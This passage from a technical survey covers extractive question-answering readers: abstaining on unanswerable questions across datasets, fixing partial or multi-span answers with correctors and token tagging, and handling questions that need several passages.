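| The same, using 30 runs of the reader per question | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect selection among the reader's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

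The last row follows from the reader's accuracy. The reader was right on about 60% of the mixed questions, so a perfect selector could return all of those answers plus enough wrong ones to bring accuracy down to 80%, which gives a coverage of about 75% (60/0.8). The ordinary calibrator closed a little under a third of the gap between raw probability and this limit. Passage length was one of its most useful inputs, and removing it lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Running the network 30 times, with different parts switched off at random each time, helped further but took 30 times the computation.

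Exact-match scoring overstates the remaining risk. The researchers read 100 confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62 were valid alternative answers or spans with slightly different boundaries.

### Confidence in an answer is not a judgement of answerability

A calibrator estimates whether this reader's answer is right, while a no-answer score is meant to estimate whether the passage supports any answer. FastQA wrongly answered "Tibetan" when asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged, although the question was answerable. A good calibrator would have withheld that answer, but a perfect test of answerability would have allowed it.

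Kamath and colleagues tested whether learning to abstain on new kinds of text also helps a system recognise unanswerable questions, and vice versa. They took the reader trained on SQuAD 1.1, chose a confidence threshold that maximised exact match on SQuAD 2.0, and treated every question with confidence below it as unanswerable. The calibrator scored 54.0 and raw probability 53.1, only slightly better than the 48.9 from always abstaining. Training the reader on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions did little for abstention on new kinds of text either. It changed the calibrated system's area under the risk-coverage curve only from 18.5 to 18.4.

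A system that faces unanswerable questions and unfamiliar text therefore needs both estimates, or one estimate trained on examples of both problems. Its developer should also include unanswerable questions when plotting the curve, because a curve based only on answerable questions leaves out false answers to unanswerable ones.

### SQuAD 2.0 readers on simpler questions

A reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 explicitly judges whether a question is answerable, but it can misjudge questions that look much easier than those in SQuAD 2.0. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don’t Know?*, wrote "where" and "when" questions about events in single sentences. For "He was arrested for his crimes", one question was "When was the arrest?" The sentence contains no time, so a reader could reject the question by answer type alone. In a harder group, the sentence contained a place or time, but not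 for the event in the question. An example is "Where is the loss?" for a sentence about a woman who went to Mexico after losing her seat in an election.

The larger BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0, correctly abstained on 78.4% of that dataset's unanswerable questions. On the new unanswerable questions, it abstained on 70 of the 246 easy ones, where the sentence contained nothing of the right type, and on 52 of the 250 hard ones, where the sentence contained something of the right type. It therefore gave false answers to 72% of the easy questions and 79% of the hard ones. Its F1 on answerable questions also fell, from 83.5 to 62.4.

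The surprising failure in the easy group makes sense given how crowdworkers built SQuAD 2.0. For every unanswerable question they wrote, the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer, so the reader had little chance to learn that a passage that mentions no time can't answer a "when" question.

Sulem and colleagues then trained BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, before training it on SQuAD 2.0. BERT had to classify each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They also tried a version with only two labels, contradiction or no contradiction.

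| Training before SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, overall F1 | Correct abstentions, nothing of the right type | Correct abstentions, something of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 28.5% | 20.8% |
| MNLI, three labels | 81.9 | 75.6% | 46.4% |
| MNLI, two labels | 82.6 | 47.2% | 26.0% |

A developer choosing among these readers by SQuAD 2.0 score would pick the last one, which is much worse on the new questions than the second. The "neither" label probably matters because it covers sentences that omit information, as the sentence about the arrest omits the time.

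How far abstention falls depends greatly on the reader, and it does not always collapse completely. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, tested three smaller readers on the same questions, averaging five training runs for each. Their BERT abstained correctly on 52% of the easy group and 39% of the hard group, well above the rates for Sulem and colleagues' larger BERT. RoBERTa reached 77% and 58%. All three readers still did worse than on SQuAD 2.0.

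### What learning to abstain does to answerable questions

Tran and colleagues compared BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a variant of BERT trained to predict whole spans) after training on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. Adding a misleading sentence to answerable passages lowered F1 by 21 to 25 points for the models trained on SQuAD 1.1 and by 23 to 27 points for those trained on SQuAD 2.0.

The SQuAD 1.1 readers switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 25% to 29% of the questions. The SQuAD 2.0 readers did so on only 8% to 11%, but on another 15% to 21% they switched from a right answer to abstaining. In those cases they apparently rejected the wrong answer but did not return to the right one.

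When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the SQuAD 2.0 readers lost only 16 to 19 points. They call this "hidden robustness", and it also appeared on five other datasets, where the added sentence lowered scores by 11.4 points on average for SQuAD 2.0 readers and 15.2 for SQuAD 1.1 readers. But a developer can rely on this robustness only where every question is known to have an answer, because a system that has to detect unanswerable questions needs the option to abstain.

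Their own attack, which used a negated sentence resembling the question, lowered scores far more, by 57 to 61 points for the SQuAD 2.0 readers. These readers switched from the right answer to abstaining on 38% to 45% of the questions, and to a wrong span on another 18% to 23%. Some of the negated sentences were odd enough to confuse a person too. Of 100 the researchers checked, 43 were fluent and meaningful, 49 were meaningful but awkward, and 8 made no sense. Still, a reader that checked the whole passage for support should rarely have abstained.

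An overall score can hide this instability. On unanswerable questions, the ordinary misleading sentences lowered the SQuAD 2.0 readers' scores by only 1 to 4 points, but the readers switched from abstaining to answering on 10% to 11% of all the unanswerable questions and from answering to abstaining on another 7% to 10%.

### A loss without an imaginary answer

Tran and Kretchmar traced these failures to two features of ordinary training. BERT's loss function treats the classification token as the answer to an unanswerable question. The training data also gives each question at most one answer, so training does not reward a model for searching further once it finds a sentence resembling the question.

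Their loss has two parts. The span loss is the usual one for answerable questions. For an unanswerable question with n tokens, it gives every token a target probability of 1/n, as both start and end, which teaches the reader to prefer none of them. The tagging loss puts each token's start score s through a sigmoid,

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

and trains the result towards 1 for the correct start and 0 for every other token. It does the same with the end scores. On an unanswerable question, all the targets are 0. The total is

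loss = 2 × span loss + tagging loss

and the reader abstains if its best span has a negative score.

The tagging loss fixes what a score of zero means, which softmax alone can't do. In the "Bald Eagle Protection Act" example, the start scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the end scores are 0, 0, 0 and 2. With these scores, the tagging loss for the unanswerable question about the treaty's name is 8.41. Lowering all eight scores by 5 leaves the span loss unchanged but cuts the tagging loss to 0.14. The full phrase then scores −6, so the reader abstains.

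To break the assumption that each question has only one answer, Tran and Kretchmar also gave about 20% of the answerable questions a second answer. They had a language model write a sentence supporting a false answer, inserted it at a random place in the passage, and counted both answers as correct during training. For example, they added a sentence crediting "Resolution 46/3" to a passage about the UN's 1948 convention on genocide.

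All the readers were trained on SQuAD 2.0. One of the tests below, SQuAD AGent, pairs questions that people wrote independently of the passage with passages found by searching for the answer. The figures are average F1 for the three encoders.

| Test questions | Ordinary training | Revised training |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | 47.3 | 65.7 |
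| Sulem and colleagues, answerable | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| Sulem and colleagues, nothing of the right type | 60.8 | 78.3 |
| Sulem and colleagues, something of the right type | 40.2 | 54.4 |
| Answerable, with a misleading sentence | 55.4 | 68.5 |
| Answerable, with a negated sentence | 29.7 | 62.0 |

The overall average, which weights answerable and unanswerable questions equally, rose from 65.5 to 71.2. On SQuAD 2.0, the revised readers gained 5 points on unanswerable questions and lost 5 on answerable ones, a pattern that raising the threshold could also produce. The ordinary readers had no tuned threshold, and a fair comparison would have given them one. But a higher threshold probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. On Sulem and colleagues' questions, abstention improved greatly on average while the score on answerable questions stayed the same, and under attack the revised readers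 abstained less when they should have answered.

The new loss alone raised the SQuAD AGent score by 14.4 points to 61.7 (the paper's text misstates the gain as 18.4) but gave no protection against added sentences. The second answers provided that protection. Neither change helped much with SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Readers trained on SQuAD AGent in the ordinary way abstained on only 27.4% of them, and the revised training raised this to just 34.1%.

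### A general test of support, or the marks of one dataset?

These results may mean that unanswerable questions teach a reader to check whether a passage supports an answer, and that this check becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data. They may instead mean that the reader learns what SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions look like.

The second explanation fits the pattern of failures better. A reader with a general check should have less trouble with the question about the time of the arrest than with a carefully disguised SQuAD 2.0 question, but the readers had more. Nor should such a reader abandon a supported answer because of a negated sentence elsewhere in the passage. Tran and Kretchmar also followed RoBERTa through three rounds of ordinary training and saw the gap between SQuAD 2.0 and SQuAD AGent widen, which suggests that the reader was specialising.

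But some of what models learn from SQuAD 2.0 does transfer. RoBERTa abstained on most of Sulem and colleagues' easy questions and still scored 66 F1 on the answerable ones, so it wasn't just abstaining more. The hidden robustness also carried over to other datasets. Training on SQuAD 2.0 seems to make models give low scores to poorly supported spans almost anywhere, while whether they abstain depends more on the kind of unanswerable question they were trained on.

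Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *You Only Pass Once*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, to judge whether a passage contained enough information. It was right 91.2% of the time on the dataset it was trained on but 68.9% on others, slightly below the 71.3% the model scored without fine-tuning when simply asked. The accuracy of a fixed internal signal from the same model fell only from 82.5% to 80.2%.

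That comparison favours the fixed signal, because Luo and colleagues reset its threshold for each new dataset but did not adjust the fine-tuned models. They set the threshold at the median score, which works only because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable. The average also combines datasets on which fine-tuning had opposite effects. Fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 lowered accuracy on RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents, from 87.0% to 75.6%, but raised it on two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts.

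Other studies of internal signals give mixed results. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, report AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90 when classifiers moved between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found that classifiers with 85% to 90% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 varied widely in performance on other data. Most likely, a model's broader training gives it a fairly general ability to tell whether a text supports an answer, while fine-tuning on one dataset makes the decision to abstain depend on that dataset's patterns. Whether or not this explanation is right, a high score on SQuAD 2.0 is weak evidence of how well a model will abstain on other kinds of text and question.

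### Testing a reader before use

A developer can find out what has gone wrong with one labelled sample of questions and passages from the new setting.

1. Sort the unanswerable questions by why they have no answer, and note whether each one's passage contains something of the right type. Put half the sample aside, keeping questions about the same document together.
2. Run the reader on the first half with its existing threshold. Calculate the over-abstention rate, and a separate false-answer rate for each kind of unanswerable question.
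3. Calculate the AUROC of the margins and compare it with the figure on the original dataset. If it has held up but the error rates have changed, the threshold is probably at fault. If it has fallen, look for the kind of question responsible.
4. Choose a new threshold on the first half, using the costs of the two errors and the share of unanswerable questions expected in use. Then measure both error rates once on the half put aside.
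5. If no threshold gives acceptable results, add training examples from the new setting and test again on fresh questions. When Kamath and colleagues had samples of the target data, retraining the reader on them worked better than training a calibrator, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.4 against 17.9.

The calibration sample should be as difficult as the questions the system will face. Collecting only hard cases can make the system abstain unnecessarily. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), with an error limit of 10%, a threshold calibrated on hard examples made the system abstain on every easy one. When the threshold was calibrated on easy examples instead, the system answered all of them and was wrong 0.8% of the time.

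## Partial answers within one passage

A reader may return only part of an answer that the passage contains in full, either because the span has the wrong boundaries or because the answer consists of several spans and the reader can return only one. A second model or a different training loss can fix some boundary errors, but multi-span answers require a reader that can return more than one span.

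### Sorting the errors

A developer can find partial answers by running the reader on answerable questions and collecting every prediction with an exact match (EM) of 0 and a token F1 above 0. A large gap between a system's EM and F1 suggests many partial answers. When Gangi Reddy and colleagues published their study in 2020, the gap was 5 to 13 points for the leading systems on SQuAD and two other leaderboards.

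Some of these predictions will simply be wrong, because an incorrect answer can share a word like "of" with the reference. The developer has to read them and sort the rest by how they differ from the reference. Gangi Reddy and colleagues did this for their RoBERTa reader's 587 partial matches on Natural Questions, and counted how many a second model could repair:

| Prediction compared with the reference | Number | Share | Repaired |
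|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | 191 | 33% | 18 (9%) |
| Too long | 165 | 28% | 62 (38%) |
| Too short at one end, too long at the other | 37 | 6% | 8 (22%) |
| Reference has several spans | 194 | 33% | Not attempted |

A prediction that is too long still gives the user the whole answer. For example, when the question was when a precipitate forms, the reader returned a definition of precipitation followed by the right phrase, "When the reaction occurs in a liquid solution". Predictions that are too short do more harm because they leave information out, and they were much harder to repair.

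### Correcting the span afterwards

The second model, called a corrector, has the same design as the reader. It takes the question and the passage, with markers around the reader's span, and chooses a span again.

Gangi Reddy and colleagues needed realistic mistakes to train the corrector. A reader makes too few mistakes on the questions it was trained on, so they divided the training set into five parts, trained a reader on four and collected its predictions on the fifth. They repeated this until every question had predictions. The corrector then learned to replace the two highest-scoring wrong spans for each question with the reference answer. It also received a copy of each question with the markers already around the reference answer, which taught it to leave correct answers unchanged.

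The corrector raised EM from 61.2 to 62.8 on the development set and from 62.4 to 63.7 on the hidden test set. Some of that gain may come from using two models. Averaging the scores of two ordinary readers gave 62.1 on the development set, so correction accounts for about 0.7 points of the improvement there, and the p-value was a borderline 0.05. The evidence from MLQA, a question set in seven languages, is firmer. A corrector trained only on English raised EM from 45.6 to 46.4 on MLQA's English passages, and the improvement over the whole test set was small but statistically significant.

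On Natural Questions, the corrector changed 450 of the reader's 3,456 answers. It corrected 109 wrong answers, replaced 45 correct answers with other correct answers, and replaced 253 wrong answers with other wrong answers, though F1 rose in more of those 253 cases than it fell. The remaining 43 changes, just under 10%, made correct answers wrong.

Some of the broken answers were still acceptable. For a question about where the cones in the eye are, the corrector shortened "in the retina" to "retina", which no longer matched the reference. Others were worse, such as when it added a singer's year of birth and stage name to his name, Jesse Frederick James Conaway.

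Gangi Reddy and colleagues concluded that the corrector had become better at making answers short and grammatical than at making them sufficient, which fits the difference between 38% and 9%. An overlong span often has surplus words that are easy to recognise, such as the opening of a definition. A span that is too short may show no sign of error. "LAAB Crew" is a complete name, and only the annotator's preference makes "From Team Sherif" part of the answer. The corrector restored those words, but it failed on 173 of the 191 short predictions.

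### Where wrong boundaries come from

Annotators often disagree about where an answer ends, so a model learns from inconsistent examples. Li, Vasardani and colleagues (2022), in *MultiSpanQA*, re-annotated Natural Questions examples that had several answer spans. They found both "University of Melbourne" and "The University of Melbourne" marked as answers. For a question about which countries the Danube flows through, the original annotation listed only nine of the ten countries in the passage. They changed the spans in 22% of the examples. Their own annotators had a written guide for each type of answer, but agreement was still only 0.86 exact-match F1.

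Annotators also differ on whether a list is one answer or several. If a passage says that English and French are Canada's official languages, SQuAD's rules allow "English and French" as a single span. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Answers Should I Give?*, recommend marking the two languages separately, because a single span doesn't show how many answers the system should find. A reader trained under one rule and tested under the other will seem to make boundary errors even when it has found both languages.

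Besides any limit on span length, the encoder's input limit can cause errors. This limit is often 512 tokens for the question and passage together. *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (Segal, Efrat and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 5% of inputs in the DROP dataset and 30% in Quoref were longer than 512 tokens. The researchers cut off the end of the passage in these cases, so their model could not return any part of an answer beyond that point.

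Other developers divide a long passage into overlapping windows and run the reader on each. Suppose each window has 384 tokens and starts 128 tokens after the previous one. An answer that occupies tokens 375 to 395 is complete in the second window, which covers tokens 129 to 512, but the first window contains only its first ten tokens. If the reader gives that fragment a higher score than the complete answer, the system returns the fragment. The problem is worse for lists, because two items at tokens 20 and 500 never appear in the same window, and a system that keeps the output of only one window loses one of them.

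### Joining the start of one answer to the end of another

An ordinary reader scores starts and ends separately, which can produce a bad span even when it has located the right answer. Suppose a passage contains two candidates, A and then B. The reader gives the start of A a probability of 0.5 and the start of B 0.4. It gives the end of A 0.4 and the end of B 0.5. Multiplying each start by each end gives:

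| | End of A (0.4) | End of B (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of A (0.5) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Start of B (0.4) | Not allowed | 0.20 |

The span from the start of A to the end of B, including the text between them, has the highest product, although nothing indicates that this long span is an answer. It ranks first because A has the higher start score and B has the higher end score.

Fajcik, Jon and Smrz (2020), in *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering*, report an example in which BERT had to name the atom bomb dropped on Hiroshima. It gave "little boy" a probability of 32.2% and "fat man", the Nagasaki bomb, 23.5%, but it gave 33.3% to the whole span from "little boy" to "fat man". That span has only 16 words, so the researchers' 30-token limit on spans does not exclude it.

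Clark and Gardner's loss, which treats every pair of a start and an end as a candidate, does not solve this. Each pair's score is still a start score plus an end score, so the pair with the best start and the best end still wins. Fajcik and colleagues instead gave each pair a score of its own. If h(i) and h(j) are the encoder's vectors for the start token i and the end token j, the score is

score(i, j) = (W h(i) + b) · h(j)

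where W is a grid of learned numbers that transforms the start vector and b is a learned vector. A softmax over all pairs turns the scores into probabilities. This *joint objective* lets the reader give A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and the merged span 0.02, which separate start and end probabilities can't do. A passage of 512 tokens has 262,144 pairs, but the researchers found that an efficient implementation often needs about as much computation as the usual method.

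The version that worked best keeps the old losses alongside the new one. If the correct span runs from token k to token m, the *compound objective* is

loss = −ln P(k, m) − ln P(k) − ln P(m)

where P(k, m) is the joint probability and the other two are the ordinary start and end probabilities. When the reader answers a question, it uses only the joint probability. The table gives EM and F1 for BERT, averaged over ten training runs:

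| | Separate start and end | Compound objective |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 81.3 / 88.7 | 81.8 / 88.5 |
| SQuAD with misleading sentences (AddSent) | 47.0 / 52.6 | 48.3 / 53.5 |
| Natural Questions | 65.7 / 78.2 | 67.8 / 78.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 / 67.2 | 53.0 / 66.8 |
| TriviaQA | 62.9 / 69.9 | 63.7 / 69.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 73.9 / 76.7 | 73.5 / 76.1 |

EM rose on five of the six datasets, while F1 barely changed and sometimes fell. A merged span that includes the right answer gets some F1 but no EM. A reader that outputs only one candidate gets a full score on both measures if the candidate is right and usually zero if it is wrong.

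The compound objective did worse on SQuAD 2.0 because BERT became less accurate at judging whether a question had an answer, falling from 79.9% to 79.3%. When the researchers removed the "no answer" option and tested only answerable questions, the compound objective again did better, with an EM of 81.5 against 80.7. A developer who needs both abstention and accurate boundaries could therefore use a separate model to decide when to abstain.

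Merged spans are not very common. Fajcik and colleagues read 200 SQuAD questions on which the two versions of BERT gave different answers. The ordinary version merged several candidate answers in ten of them, and the compound version did so in none. In four of the ten, the question clearly asked for one thing. For example, the ordinary version returned three sons with their dates when asked which of Genghis Khan's sons with Börte was born last.

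The larger gain on Natural Questions is partly an artefact of scoring. In the version of the dataset the researchers used, any one span of a multi-span answer counts as fully correct. They examined 100 predictions for questions with multi-span answers. Ordinary BERT merged several spans in 22 and returned a single item in 59. With the compound objective, it merged spans in 4 and returned a single item in 77. The score went up, but a user who wanted the whole list would more often get one item instead of a merged span containing at least two.

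The choice of probabilities may also matter less in a stronger system. *R2-D2* (Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues, 2021) uses a reader built on ELECTRA that multiplies the joint probability by the ordinary start and end probabilities and by the probability that the passage contains an answer. Leaving some of these out when choosing the span made no significant difference. The joint objective still has a practical advantage because it makes a limit on answer length almost unnecessary. Removing the 30-token limit lowered ordinary BERT's EM on SQuAD by 0.33 points and the compound version's by only 0.03, so a developer using the joint objective can drop the limit and stop cutting off long answers.

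### Tagging each token

In DROP, the answers to a multi-answer question are about 30 words apart on average. To return them without the text in between, Segal and colleagues replaced the start and end scores with a label for every token, a method that software already used to find names in text. B marks the first token of an answer span, I marks any later token in the same span, and O marks a token outside the answer. For part of the list of pasta in Italian wedding soup, the correct tags are:

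| cavatelli | , | acini | di | pepe | , | pastina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | O | B | I | I | O | B |

The software reads off the three spans "cavatelli", "acini di pepe" and "pastina". A tagger can also abstain by labeling every token O, which leaves the output empty.

The network gives each token a probability for each of the three tags. Choosing the most probable tag for each token can produce an invalid sequence, because an I has to follow a B or another I. Suppose "acini" gets 0.5 for O, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for I, while "di" gets 0.8 for I, 0.15 for O and 0.05 for B. The most probable tags are O and then I, which is not allowed. Of the permitted pairs, B and then I has the highest product, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the software recovers the start of the name. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best permitted sequence for a whole passage without trying every combination.

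A simpler scheme uses only I and O and treats each unbroken run of I tags as a span. It can't separate two answers with no token between them, but such pairs are very rare in these datasets.

When a dataset gives answers as strings without positions, it doesn't specify which mention of an answer the network should be trained to tag. One DROP question asks who received over 50% of the vote. The passage mentions Barack Obama twice, first with 48.4% and then with 50.5%, and only the second mention supports the answer. Segal and colleagues trained the network without specifying the mention. They listed every tagging that marks each correct answer at least once and trained the network to increase the total probability of these taggings. Training it to tag every mention instead lowered EM on DROP from 77.9 to 76.2.

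The results below are EM on the development questions whose answers are spans. They use RoBERTa and the simpler tagging scheme.

| | DROP, all | DROP, multi-span | DROP, single-span | Quoref, all | Quoref, multi-span | Quoref, single-span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end scores | 70.6 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 73.9 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| Tagging | 78.4 | 56.8 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 59.3 | 81.4 |
| Both, with a module that chooses | 80.5 | 58.5 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 57.9 | 81.6 |

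The best results are 9.9 points above the ordinary reader on DROP and 5.5 on Quoref. Most of the gain comes from multi-span questions, on which a single-span reader always scores zero. These are about one in eight questions in DROP and one in eleven in Quoref, so tagging helps users who ask for lists by more than the overall gain. Tagging did not lower scores on single-span questions.

A system with both methods must decide which to use, and it can choose wrongly. In a version with the full B, I and O tags, the module that makes this choice wrongly avoided the tagger for 3.7% of multi-span questions in DROP and 7.2% in Quoref, which made a complete answer impossible. The system in *Activity report analysis with automatic single or multi span answer extraction* (Choudhary, Sridhar and Visser, 2022), which answers questions about logs of events in a home, first uses a classifier to decide whether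 a question needs one span or several. If the classifier predicts several, the system judges each sentence separately and returns the relevant ones whole. This avoids cutting a name in half but includes more surrounding text.

### Other ways to return several spans

MultiSpanQA is a larger test, with 6,536 Google questions whose answers have between 2 and 21 spans. About 80% have two or three. An expanded version adds similar numbers of single-span and unanswerable questions. The main score for MultiSpanQA is F1, which combines precision and recall over spans. A returned span is correct only if it exactly matches a reference span.

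Li and colleagues tried to adapt an ordinary BERT reader by returning all its high-scoring spans. They kept the 20 best spans, removed overlaps and tuned a threshold. This method scored 14.4, compared with 56.5 for a tagger with the same encoder. Training the reader to return the shortest span that covers the whole list scored only 0.6.

Three other methods work better:

- Repeated extraction runs a single-span reader several times. After it returns "cavatelli", the system asks the question again with "except cavatelli" added, and continues until the reader abstains. If the reader abstains too early, the system leaves out items.
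- Number prediction first estimates how many answers there are, then returns that many of the highest-scoring spans that do not overlap.
- Scoring all spans gives every possible span its own score and predicts a threshold for the question. The system returns the spans above the threshold. The best-known example is SpanQualifier, from 2023.

Zhang and colleagues compared tagging with the first two. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Correct after Answer*, compared all four. Both groups used the smaller RoBERTa model, and the table gives their exact-match F1 on development questions:

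| | DROP (Zhang) | Quoref (Zhang) | MultiSpanQA, half single-answer (Zhang) | MultiSpanQA (Lin) | MultiSpanQA expanded (Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 62.9 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 69.1 | 65.0 |
| Repeated extraction | 60.4 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| Number prediction | 59.1 | 64.6 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Scoring all spans | | | | 71.6 | 67.0 |

Predicting the number of answers performed worst in every column. Zhang and colleagues examined 6,857 questions to see whether a person could tell the number of answers from the question alone. In DROP and Quoref, more than 70% of questions indicate the number, for example by asking "which two players". In MultiSpanQA, 76% of questions give no such indication, because people who search the web rarely know how many answers to expect. The model then has to estimate the number from the passage, and a wrong estimate makes it omit correct spans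 or add incorrect ones.

Telling BART, a model that writes its answers, to expect the wrong number of answers can sharply lower its score. BART scored 64.0 on MultiSpanQA without help. The score fell to 39.7 when the researchers added a number predicted by a separate classifier to the question. When BART stated the number itself before listing the answers, it scored 64.9. BART can ignore the number in that arrangement.

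Whether tagging or repeated extraction works better seems to depend on the questions. Tagging did better on the version of MultiSpanQA in which every question has several answers, while repeated extraction did better on both versions that include single-answer questions. A likely reason is that repeated extraction begins as an ordinary single-span reader, so on a single-answer question it only has to stop after one step. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that each repetition makes the model compare the question with the passage again. Neither group tested these explanations directly.

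Scoring all spans gave the best results in Lin and colleagues' tests, but it beat tagging by only 2.5 points on the basic set and 2.0 on the expanded one. The encoder makes a bigger difference. On the MultiSpanQA leaderboard, a tagger scores 56.5 with the smaller BERT and 69.2 with the larger RoBERTa, and replacing the RoBERTa tagger with SpanQualifier raises the score to 72.8. The top entry, at 73.1, combines several models trained on extra, automatically generated list questions. The entries date from 2022 and 2023.

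Li and colleagues' best model scored 72.7 when the answers were people and 29.3 when they were descriptions, which have less clear boundaries. It also did better on answers with more than seven spans (76.7) than on those with two or three (58.7), probably because a long list usually follows a regular pattern.

### Extra items, split spans and lost connections

A reader that can return several spans can also return too many. Segal and colleagues' system was asked which two nationalities had the same number of immigrants in Bahrain. The passage gave 45,000 for both Pakistanis and Filipinos, but the system returned Indonesians as well. It gave three answers to a question that called for two because a tagger has no rule that fixes the number of spans.

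It can also split one answer into two. Another correct answer began "Spain lost all the territories", and the system returned one span ending at "all the" and another beginning with "territories". This can happen when the tagger puts a B in the middle of an answer. The scheme with only I and O tags avoids that error, though a stray O would still split the span.

These errors are frequent. Lin and colleagues counted them on 653 MultiSpanQA questions with 1,911 correct answers. A tagger returned 1,303 correct spans, 315 partly correct ones and 565 wrong ones. It returned the most correct spans of any system in the comparison, and also the most wrong ones.

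Their remedy extends the corrector to lists of spans. A classifier sorts the returned spans into correct, partly correct and wrong. The system keeps the correct ones, deletes the wrong ones and sends the partly correct ones to the corrector. For a question about where the Pride of Britain Awards took place, one reader returned five spans. The system kept "Dorchester Hotel", deleted "Daily Mirror" and corrected the other three, including "the London Studios in 2000". It ended with exactly the three correct venues.

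With the RoBERTa tagger, this raised F1 from 69.1 to 72.3. Precision rose from 66.2 to 72.4 and recall stayed at 72.1, so the improvement came from removing bad spans. The classifier kept 95% of the correct spans but deleted only 27% of the wrong ones. The corrector received 223 spans, fixed 52 and broke 11. SpanQualifier's F1 rose less, from 71.6 to 72.5, and its recall fell by 1.5 points because the classifier deleted some correct answers.

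The method can't restore an item that the reader never returned. By Lin and colleagues' estimate, even the best systems miss about a third of the correct answers, so the most direct kind of partial answer remains largely unsolved. A developer who cares more about getting complete lists than about avoiding occasional extra items should be careful with any such filter.

Even a complete set of spans can mislead if it leaves out the words that connect them. One MultiSpanQA question is about the last year of the Toyota Matrix. In the passage, sales ended in 2013 in the United States and in 2014 in Canada. A system that returns "2013" and "2014" does not show the user which country each year applies to. Li and colleagues classified 9.6% of their questions as having answers that are each correct in a different context. For another 4.5%, the spans describe the same thing in different words, so leaving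 one out does no harm. *Zero-Shot Complex Question-Answering on Long Scientific Documents* (2025) describes a more serious case, a question about treatments for facial redness from acne, where different spans may apply to different levels of severity. Showing each span inside its sentence is a simple way to keep the condition visible.

### Recent work and language models

*ViQA-COVID* (2025), a set of Vietnamese questions about COVID-19, still uses tagging with BERT-style models for multi-span questions. The survey *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) describes tagging, number prediction and SpanQualifier as the main ways to extract several spans.

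Language models can list any number of answers without a special output layer, but in early tests they had trouble with exact answer boundaries. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one worked example and tested it on MultiSpanQA's multi-answer questions. It scored 53.3 on exact-match F1 and 79.3 on a measure that gives credit for overlapping text. Asking it to state the number of answers first raised these scores to 63.5 and 82.4. A small BART model trained on the full dataset scored 66.8 and 81.2, so GPT-3.5 found about as much of the content but copied it less precisely.

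GPT-3.5 also returned too much when a list was not needed. When Lin and colleagues gave it several worked examples, it scored 68.6 on questions with several answers but only 49.1 on the expanded set, where many questions have one answer or none. Fewer than half the spans it returned there were correct. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these scores are mainly useful for knowing which errors to look for.

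Newer studies routinely ask language models for several spans. *Few-Shot Prompting for Extractive Quranic QA with Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2025) defines the task as returning one or more exact spans from a passage of the Qur'an. In Recski and colleagues' test on research papers, annotators marked 78 evidence spans in the 47 relevant excerpts. The researchers gave three of the four language models a second prompt that encouraged them to select more text.

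Extraction may be harder for some models, but not others, when a passage contains several answers. *PubMedCausal* (2026) tested small language models on a related task, extracting causes and their effects from biomedical text. Two Llama models did worse when a text contained several cause-effect pairs, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B did better. Developers choosing between models should therefore test questions with one answer and questions with several separately, since the model with the best overall score may not be the best at extracting several answers.

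## Answers that need several passages

Some questions cannot be answered from any single passage. A reader that takes passages one at a time and returns its highest-scoring span will get these questions wrong or answer only part of them, even if the search has found every passage needed. Several repairs exist, each suited to a different kind of question. It is hard to tell from a test score alone whether a system combines its passages.

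### Chains, collections and combinations

In a *chain*, one passage supplies a name that the system needs before it can use the next. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", the system needs one passage that identifies the first president as Sam Nujoma and another that gives Nujoma's successor as Hifikepunye Pohamba.

In a *collection*, the answer is a list whose items are in different documents. For example, the answers to "What players were drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?" may be spread over many players' articles.

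In a *combination*, the answer follows from several facts but no passage states it. One question in DROP, a dataset with many arithmetic questions, asks how many people live in the towns of Cahul, Soroca and Orhei combined. The populations are 28,763, 22,196 and 21,065, so the answer is 72,024. DROP puts all three figures in one passage, but they could also be in three separate articles. Comparisons are combinations too, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first.

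A reader that processes each passage separately handles all three questions badly. The passage about Namibia's first president shares most of the question's words and contains a person's name, so the reader is likely to return "Sam Nujoma". For the Nets question it returns only one player, and for the towns question it may return a single population, such as "28,763".

Only the answer about the Nets is a partial answer in the strict sense. "Sam Nujoma" and "28,763" share no words with the correct answers, so they score an F1 of 0. A developer who searches for partial answers by word overlap will miss both.

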